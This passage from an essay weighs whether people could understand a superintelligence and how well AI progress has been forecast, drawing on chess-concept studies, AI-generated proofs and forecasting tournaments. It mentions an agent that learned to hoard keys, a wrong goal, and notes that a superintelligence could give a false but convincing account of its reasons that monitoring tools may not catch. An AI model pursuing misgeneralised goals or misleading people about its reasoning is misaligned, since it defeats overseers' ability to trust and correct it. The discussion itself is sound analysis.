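When someone fails to understand an explanation, Deutsch can say that the person had the wrong interests or background. That could be true, but it makes his theory very hard to test. He has more difficulty with his own guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes already have good enough hardware and still don't understand quantum mechanics. So universal hardware doesn't guarantee understanding, and Deutsch needs to show that the human program is universal too. The best evidence is that people have explained stars, germs and atoms, which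 evolution never prepared them for. But people with a limit to their understanding would have much the same record until they reached it.

Critics also say that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Given unlimited paper and time, a person could compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give enormous results. The person would then have a number but no better idea of what it meant. The philosopher John Searle made a related point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's thoughts on paper might also fail to understand them.

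Limits of time and memory can also matter as much as limits on the kinds of ideas a human brain can grasp. Someone who lives to 80 has fewer than half a million waking hours. If an explanation takes ten million hours to read, nobody will ever understand it, even if human brains can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A thousand people could share the reading, but each would know only a small part. How often this would happen depends on how many of the things a superintelligence knows have short explanations. Many complicated things do, which is why a physicist can explain why a kettle boils without following every molecule. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding such shortcuts, but some truths may have no short explanation.

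Deutsch's solution is to give people more memory and speed. He likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. But the important results of work with a pencil still end up in the person's head, whereas someone with a large enough addition to the brain is no longer a human being of the kind alive today. Vinge never denied that such people might keep up. He and Deutsch disagree much less than they seem to, because Deutsch is talking about what people could become and Vinge about what they can grasp as they are.

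### McGinn, Chomsky and closed minds

The opposite view is that every evolved mind has truths it can never understand. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and it would be odd if the human brain, another product of evolution, were the first without any such limit. The linguist Noam Chomsky regards this as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. He distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which are beyond the mental faculty people use to do science. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection rarely produces abilities beyond those that help organisms reproduce, and our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children.

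The philosopher Colin McGinn has worked out this idea in the most detail and named it cognitive closure. He defines a type of mind as closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that thing. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it. The obstacle must also hold in principle, which excludes a lack of time or money. Finally, it must be complete, leaving no way to arrive at a true theory. By this standard the ten-million-hour explanation isn't a case of closure, so Deutsch could be right about closure and people could still understand very little.

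McGinn thinks people can't understand how the brain produces consciousness, or the truth about free will and the self. He says the answers exist and aren't supernatural. But people understand things by breaking them into basic parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness can't be understood that way. No matter how long someone studies the grey matter, they will still be baffled that it gives rise to an experience of colour.

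Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn has shown only that people find the subject baffling. McGinn says that the head spins and that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of it. Such feelings are evidence that the true theory might not seem intuitive, but not that people can't discover it. Quantum mechanics makes heads spin too, yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) add in *The end of science?* that McGinn's claim that people will never explain consciousness is less modest than it looks, because he has to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't fit. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never grasp curved space-time because they evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but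 people did come to understand curved space-time.

Even if there are truths that people can't grasp, a superintelligence would be incomprehensible only if it could grasp some of them and they mattered to what it does. Human limits alone don't show that it could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every finite mind, evolved or not, has thoughts it can't think, so a superintelligence would have limits too. The truths might also have little bearing on what it does. McGinn's examples come from philosophy, and someone who will never understand how brains produce consciousness can still understand a power station, and might understand most of what a superintelligence builds.

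### Having a theory and having a feel for it

Boudry and colleagues think this dispute confuses representational access, the ability to produce an accurate theory of something, with imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of the theory once people have it. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but its properties are easy to work out. Each corner of a square has two coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so a square has 2² = 4 corners. A cube has 2³ = 8, and a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

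People extend what they can perceive and understand mostly with tools, notation and other people. They can't see X-rays, but they can see the image X-rays leave on film. Writing holds more than memory does. No scientist could model the climate in their head, so they use equations and computers. Probably no single person understands every detail of how physicists found the Higgs boson, but the physicists together do. Boudry and colleagues argue that people can go on combining such aids without any obvious end. They suggest that other animals are like adding machines, built for fixed tasks, while humans with their tools are more like a universal computer. If there is a limit, they expect it to feel more like wading into a swamp than hitting a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last but no particular step being impossible. On this view, Vinge's wall across the future would also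 be a gradual increase in difficulty.

Intuition can improve as well, though more slowly. It once seemed absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Students of quantum mechanics start by trusting the mathematics and calculating everything, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this sense partly through metaphors, which can build on one another. Newton made sense of orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later made sense of the atom by comparing it to the solar system. Physicists have since dropped his model, but it helped them reach a better one.

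This is a convincing case against fixed limits on human understanding, but a weaker case that people could understand a superintelligence, because humans still do the understanding when they use aids such as telescopes and equations. If an AI finds the theory, checks it and puts it to use, it's a stretch to say that people have extended their minds. Boudry and colleagues do recognise that science might go beyond human comprehension, with people owning accurate theories that none of them can follow.

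Scientists have to discover how nature works, but a superintelligence could explain itself to people. Following an idea is far easier than finding it, which is why many teenagers learn calculus even though inventing it took someone like Newton. A superintelligence trying to help people understand could look for the right examples and metaphors and adjust them to each listener. Experiments could partly settle whether this works.

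### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of whether people can understand a more capable machine, because machines have played it better than people for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers looked for familiar chess concepts in the activity of its neural network and found many of them. So a system that learns without human teaching can arrive at some of the same ideas as people.

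Human concepts and a network's concepts don't overlap completely. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. A network processes a position in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the early layers, the researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Guessing would score 50% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Either the network drops human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move, or it stores them in a form that the researchers' method doesn't detect.

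In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't know, and then teach those ideas to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For each position, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers searched for directions along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. They preferred directions that involved as few of the network's internal quantities as possible, so that each would capture one idea.

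Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts before any person saw them, keeping only those that tested as both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI that didn't have it and checked whether that AI then played such positions better. To test whether it was new, they checked whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between humans.

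The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn on that side with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

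Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often each found AlphaZero's moves.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 25 |
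| Third | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, by 22.5 percentage points on average, but the numbers behind this are small. Judging by the percentages, the first three players were probably scored out of 12 and the fourth out of 16, which would mean the fourth solved one more puzzle than before. Some of the gain could also come from practice or easier puzzles. The players' comments are at least as informative as their scores. They said they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb.

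Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught the grandmasters by example alone. The grandmasters gained a feel for concepts that nobody had put into a theory, whereas with the tesseract people have an exact theory but no feel for it.

The study shows that a superhuman system can have useful ideas that the best human players lack but can learn quickly. It can't show how many of the system's ideas are like this, because the filters removed any concept that another AI couldn't easily learn. They probably also removed any concept that people couldn't understand, and nobody tried to teach the discarded ones. AlphaZero is also superhuman at only one thing, a game that the players had studied all their lives, and it shares their board, rules and goal. A superintelligence would have to explain itself to people who lacked most of that common ground.

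### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics is a harder test, since AI now produces new results faster than mathematicians can read them. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a well-known conjecture about quantum computers with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the best-known quantum speedups, such as the one for factoring large numbers, exploit a hidden pattern in the input. The conjecture mattered because nobody knew whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster on random inputs, which hardly ever have such a pattern.

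The conjecture is about polynomials, formulas that multiply variables together and add up the results. Suppose that every variable is 0 or 1, that the formula multiplies at most d of them at a time, and that its value always lies between 0 and 1 but varies a fair amount from one input to another. According to the conjecture, at least one variable must then have a noticeable influence on the value, however many variables there are. The influence can shrink as d grows, but only at a moderate rate. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

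An AI system took three days to find a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had eluded people for well over a decade, but specialists could follow the proof once they had it. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed that it was correct. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, also explained that the result showed most of his colleagues had been right. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians.

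A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results on a single day. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs yet. One of them settled the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than existing methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told him, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She complained that much of the proof was unclear and cited earlier work without saying why it applied. That sounds more like bad writing than superhuman thought, and one day isn't long to read a difficult proof. But there can be too many proofs for people to work through, even if they could understand any one of them.

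An explanation can also be too long for people to follow. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The result came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Lean code includes every small step that a human author would skip, so the ideas may fit into a much shorter paper. Until somebody extracts them, people have a correct account of something that nobody follows as a whole, which is the situation Boudry and colleagues described.

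In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a stand-in for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Their complaint is about priorities. They do not say that the proofs are beyond human understanding, and they would have little reason to ask for more understanding if they thought so.

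These proofs probably lead us to overestimate how much a superintelligence could explain to people. The models that wrote them learned from human mathematics and mostly answered questions that humans had asked, in terms that humans had defined. A more advanced system could pose its own questions and answer them using layers of new concepts, each of which people would have to learn before the next. People may still be able to understand those answers, but it could take them a very long time.

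### Explaining the machine itself

Understanding what a mind has discovered is different from understanding the mind. A student can follow Einstein's theory without knowing how Einstein's brain came up with it. Interpretability researchers seek this second kind of understanding for AI systems by trying to explain what goes on inside neural networks.

Researchers have a large advantage over people who study brains, because they can read every number in a network, record its activity as it works, change any part and run it again. But they haven't fully explained today's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal of complete explanation, which had proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Researchers have had more success translating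 a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

This is some evidence against the hope that people could understand a superintelligence by taking it apart. If they can't fully explain a present-day model when they can inspect all its parts, they are unlikely to do better with a larger and stranger one, unless other AI systems help. This difficulty isn't evidence that models have thoughts beyond human comprehension. A network can be hard to explain because training produces billions of numbers that interact in complicated ways, and weather systems are also hard to explain even though they aren't intelligent. People also understand one another fairly well by asking for reasons, without a complete account of the brain.

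People could ask a superintelligence for its reasons, but they would need a way to tell whether its answer was true. Vlerick and Boudry point out that people can perfectly understand a false theory. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, makes good sense to people who study it. A superintelligence that could find the explanation clearest to people could also find a false one that seemed just as clear. A program such as Lean can catch an error in a mathematical proof even if no human reader does, but nothing comparable yet exists for checking a mind's account of why it did something. The nearest substitute is tools that read its internal activity.

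## What can be forecast about the world afterwards, and how well forecasts have done

People deciding now what to build or prevent need forecasts, because explanations after the fact come too late to help them. Karl Popper, whose account of how knowledge grows Deutsch adopted, made a general argument against long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper was attacking Marxists and others who thought they had found the laws of where society is heading. But as a Mises Wire article notes, his argument doesn't refer to Marxist doctrine and would refute anyone who claims to predict history. It should apply especially strongly to an intelligence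 explosion, when knowledge would grow faster than ever.

Popper wrote that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

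But the same forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, through manufacturing methods that nobody had invented at the time. Most mathematicians are confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though nobody has proved it. So Popper's argument rules out forecasts of ideas that nobody has had yet, but not forecasts of how fast people will make progress, what no discovery can achieve, or what someone in a given position has reason to do. Popper accepted much of this. He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a price cap will do, and ruled out only predictions of developments that new knowledge might influence.

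After an intelligence explosion, that could be nearly all of them. Forecasters therefore need to find something that new knowledge wouldn't change.

### Limits that no intelligence can pass

Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics and mathematics to work out what could happen after the Singularity. In 1998 people often said that anything physics allows would then become possible, and treated this as a reason to stop thinking about it. Nielsen replied that people don't know very well what physics allows and can learn more without waiting for the machines. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since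 the 1920s, so physicists could have discovered this limit on future technology half a century earlier.

Nielsen's example from computer science was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, is easy to work out if the whole network is written out. In this problem, a short program describes the circuit instead. A page of text can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest of these circuits grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen wrote that the proof covered quantum computers too, but in 1998 that was widely believed, not proved.

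Two results from late 2026 show why it matters whether a limit is proved or only believed. The first concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer has to write down every one. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. By that proof, no method can do better, including any a superintelligence might find. If n is a million, then ignoring constant factors, n² is a trillion steps and n^(9/4) is about 32 trillion. A forecast that a superintelligence would eventually need only about n² steps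 would have been wrong by a factor of about 30.

The second result, by contrast, contradicted what theorists had assumed. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. After years of failing to bring the exponent below 2, theorists adopted the working assumption that nobody ever would, and used it to argue that many other problems were also hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted that assumption by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The gain is tiny, since the new exponent would save less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers.

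People usually infer a limit because clever people have failed to get past it. That failure is decent evidence about what people will manage next year, but poor evidence about what a mind much better at the subject could do. A mathematical proof, such as the one that the exponent can't go below 2, holds however capable the mind is. Physical limits are less certain than proofs but more certain than limits inferred from human failure, because they depend on theories that experiments support but could still overturn.

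Forecasters can mostly use limits only to work out what won't happen. Nielsen admitted that the limits he listed were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. A superintelligence might also get around a limit by changing the task, for instance by accepting an approximate answer when the exact one takes too long. A limit is more informative when combined with a motive. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed, and the motive is that resources are useful for most goals.

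### Competition, and the values of the builders

Competition might make behaviour predictable even if nobody knows what the competitors want. An economist doesn't have to know a shopkeeper's tastes to predict that a shop will close if it always sells at a loss. Hanson used this reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of "ems", human minds copied from particular brains and run on computers. If an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, so the copies multiply until wages fall to about the cost of the hardware and electricity. Total wealth grows enormously in the meantime. Even if most ems refused to work on such terms, the few who were willing could be copied to fill every job.

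This works only if there are many competitors, and Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be. A single dominant power could set wages wherever it liked. Sandberg wrote that a power would need four things to reach that position. It would need a technology that no other technology could stop, a lead long enough to keep rivals from developing their own, a way to detect those rivals, and the will to use its power even if desperate groups retaliated irrationally. He thought this unlikely, since nobody develops such technologies in isolation, and pointed out that the United States had been unable to control the development of nuclear weapons elsewhere. His argument is reasonable for technologies that spread slowly enough for others to catch up, but weaker for an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months could equal decades of progress. Several superintelligences might also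 agree not to compete, and they might be better than people at checking that the others kept to the agreement.

Bostrom proposed that forecasters try to work out what the builders of the first superintelligence will want. The builders would give it its values, and its technology would let it make the world fit them. He called this the track hypothesis. Each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time defines an end state, the arrangement of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track to an end state, they continue until they reach it. If only a few values are plausible, there are only a few tracks, and forecasters can give each one a probability.

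Even a forecaster who correctly predicted the builders' goal could know little about the world that would result. Bostrom conceded that if the builders wanted as much pleasure as possible, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most.

A worse problem is Bostrom's assumption that the machine would share its builders' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. Developers can't be sure what goal a system has learned in training, as with the agent that hoarded keys when it was supposed to open chests. There are far more ways to get a value slightly wrong than to get it right, so allowing for such errors turns a few tracks into many. The founders, investors and government behind a project may also disagree. They would probably compromise, and most people don't want to fill the universe with as much as possible of any one thing. The track hypothesis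 is better as a source of conditional forecasts. If a group succeeds in building a superintelligence that pursues the kind of world the group wants, that kind of world becomes much more likely, and people can find out beforehand what the group wants.

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky, who was still in his teens, objected to nearly all forecasts about life after the Singularity. He argued that people imagine the future by changing one thing about the present and leaving everything else at its default. Those defaults are just observed patterns that come from evolution, from how matter behaves at everyday scales, or from bargaining among mortals, and he thought none of these would survive. He expected superintelligent design to override evolution. He considered everyday matter wasteful, because a basketball in flight traces one simple curve with septillions of particles, each of which could be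 computing something. A superintelligence, he thought, would rather have a simulated basketball and an enormous computer. As for bargaining, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources, or more than one agent. He held that anyone arguing about life after the Singularity had to be able to program the argument into an AI that started with no assumptions.

Many popular forecasts fail that test. Someone who wonders which jobs will be left for people has assumed that there will still be jobs, employers and people. Yudkowsky's claim about the basketball is also a forecast, but the regularities it relies on are sturdier than the ones behind those popular forecasts: computation is useful, and a lump of matter can do only so much of it. The theorem about matrices passes his test as it stands, and the case for competition passes if it is stated as a conditional: if several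 agents want the same scarce thing, some of them won't get all they want.

### A century in a decade

People may also be able to forecast how fast things will change without knowing what the changes will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

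Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these would allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold each year. If AI effort equalled human effort, and each counted as 1, the total would rise from 2 to about 26 after one year and about 626 after two. The trends can't continue for ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of 10,000 or so before they hit limits such as the supply of electricity.

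More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. A drug trial takes years however many researchers are waiting for the result, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such fields to speed up less than mathematics or computer science. Hanson objected more broadly in 1998 that cheaper thinking reduces the cost of some kinds of production only once, so the economy makes a single jump in size and there is no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. The 25-fold figure partly answers this objection, because it describes a cost that keeps falling. But it is much less certain than the multiplication suggests that the cost would fall for long enough to yield a century's worth of discoveries.

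MacAskill and Moorhouse convey what such a decade might be like by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Each event comes ten times sooner after the start of 1925, so the first Moon landing happens about 4.45 years in instead of 44.5.

| Event | When it happened or how long it took | In the compressed decade |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | 1931 | Late 1925 |
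| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | Mid-1926 |
| First test of an atomic bomb | July 1945 | Early 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days in 1962 | 31 hours in late 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | July 1969 | Mid-1929 |
| Second World War | 6 years | About 7 months |

If everything sped up equally, human thought included, history would take the same course and nobody would notice the change. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people stay the same. It would be like living through the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

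A surprising amount of this was already on paper by 1925. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation for how fast a rocket can go in 1903, and in 1923 Hermann Oberth argued in a book that rockets could carry people into space. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1925. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*.

Other developments depended on ideas that nobody had yet, as Popper would have expected. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, hoped to put all of mathematics on a complete and provably consistent foundation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that this was impossible. The theory of computation, which made it possible to say what a computer is, dates from 1936, so nobody in 1925 could have predicted computer science without first inventing some of it.

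The social consequences were harder to foresee than the inventions. Wells imagined bombs that go on exploding for days, and a terrible war after which the survivors set up a world government. He was right that physics would produce such a weapon but wrong about how it would work, and his biggest mistake was about what people would do next. Countries built thousands of the bombs over decades and have used none in war since 1945. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that within a century living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold and people would work about 15 hours a week. He was about right on living standards, but people still work far longer hours.

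### Long-range forecasts

Good wrote in 1965 that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but not superhuman. His range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended, and it looks much more plausible in December 2026 than it did ten years earlier.

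Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also wrote that if the Singularity was not coming, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but total computing power kept growing, which counts in his favour. Still, one good forecast proves little, and people remember this one partly because it has aged well. In 1998 Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" T-shirts, though he called 2005 a target date, not a prediction.

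Larger samples of forecasts show that some things can be predicted decades ahead, but that expertise in a subject doesn't always help. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had judges grade the list in 2002, they rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half in other fields. Computing had an unusually steady trend that forecasters could extend. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

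### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

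The four mistakes were related, since anyone who underestimates AI in general will get all four measures wrong. The forecasters were too optimistic about another technology, expecting machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove dozens of times more of it in 2024 than the machines did. Across all the questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the individuals, but showed no advantage over extending the trend.

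Forecasters were also cautious about AI in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 estimated a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on one of the unsolved problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that within 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations sometimes break down.

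The question's rules make this apparent miss harder to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. OpenAI's proof can't meet that condition before September 2028, so even 10% was too high for 2027. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

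The forecasters' reasons are more revealing than their probabilities. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and they were right about the forecasting question whatever they thought about the mathematics. Others argued, wrongly, that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI couldn't make. Many who gave high probabilities relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, whose team at Google DeepMind was working with mathematicians on one of the problems and who thought they might solve it within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the timing, but a different company solved it.

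Some forecasts go out of date while the survey is still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In the spring of 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

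People who expect a very fast transformation have made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's three years, 2025 to 2027, would take about 4.6 years and end in the summer of 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the later events in the scenario depend on AI speeding up its own development. By its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had moved its expected dates slightly earlier again. Even 65% of the *AI 2027* pace is very fast by most experts' standards. The median expert in the spring 2026 survey put artificial general intelligence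 at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

Forecasting records depend heavily on who grades them and how bold the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investor, made 69 year-ahead forecasts between 2018 and 2025 and counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard of the same name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely released models would decline.

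Humans may not be the best forecasters for much longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a survey, published that February, which asked superforecasters when AI would beat their score on a test called ForecastBench. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have kept improving. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it gives no reason to think the models will stop at parity.

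### Capabilities and their consequences

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Around the start of 2025, they forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of the year and what would follow from it.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
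| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and two of them were almost exact. The forecast of AI revenue was too low by nearly half, and the forecast of public concern about AI was about three times too high. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

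The forecasters had many past scores to help them predict test results, but less evidence for predicting consequences. Consequences also depend on how customers, voters and governments respond to a capability, which can't be predicted from test scores. The same gap appeared in forecasts about dangerous uses. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had expected models to be of little help to non-experts.

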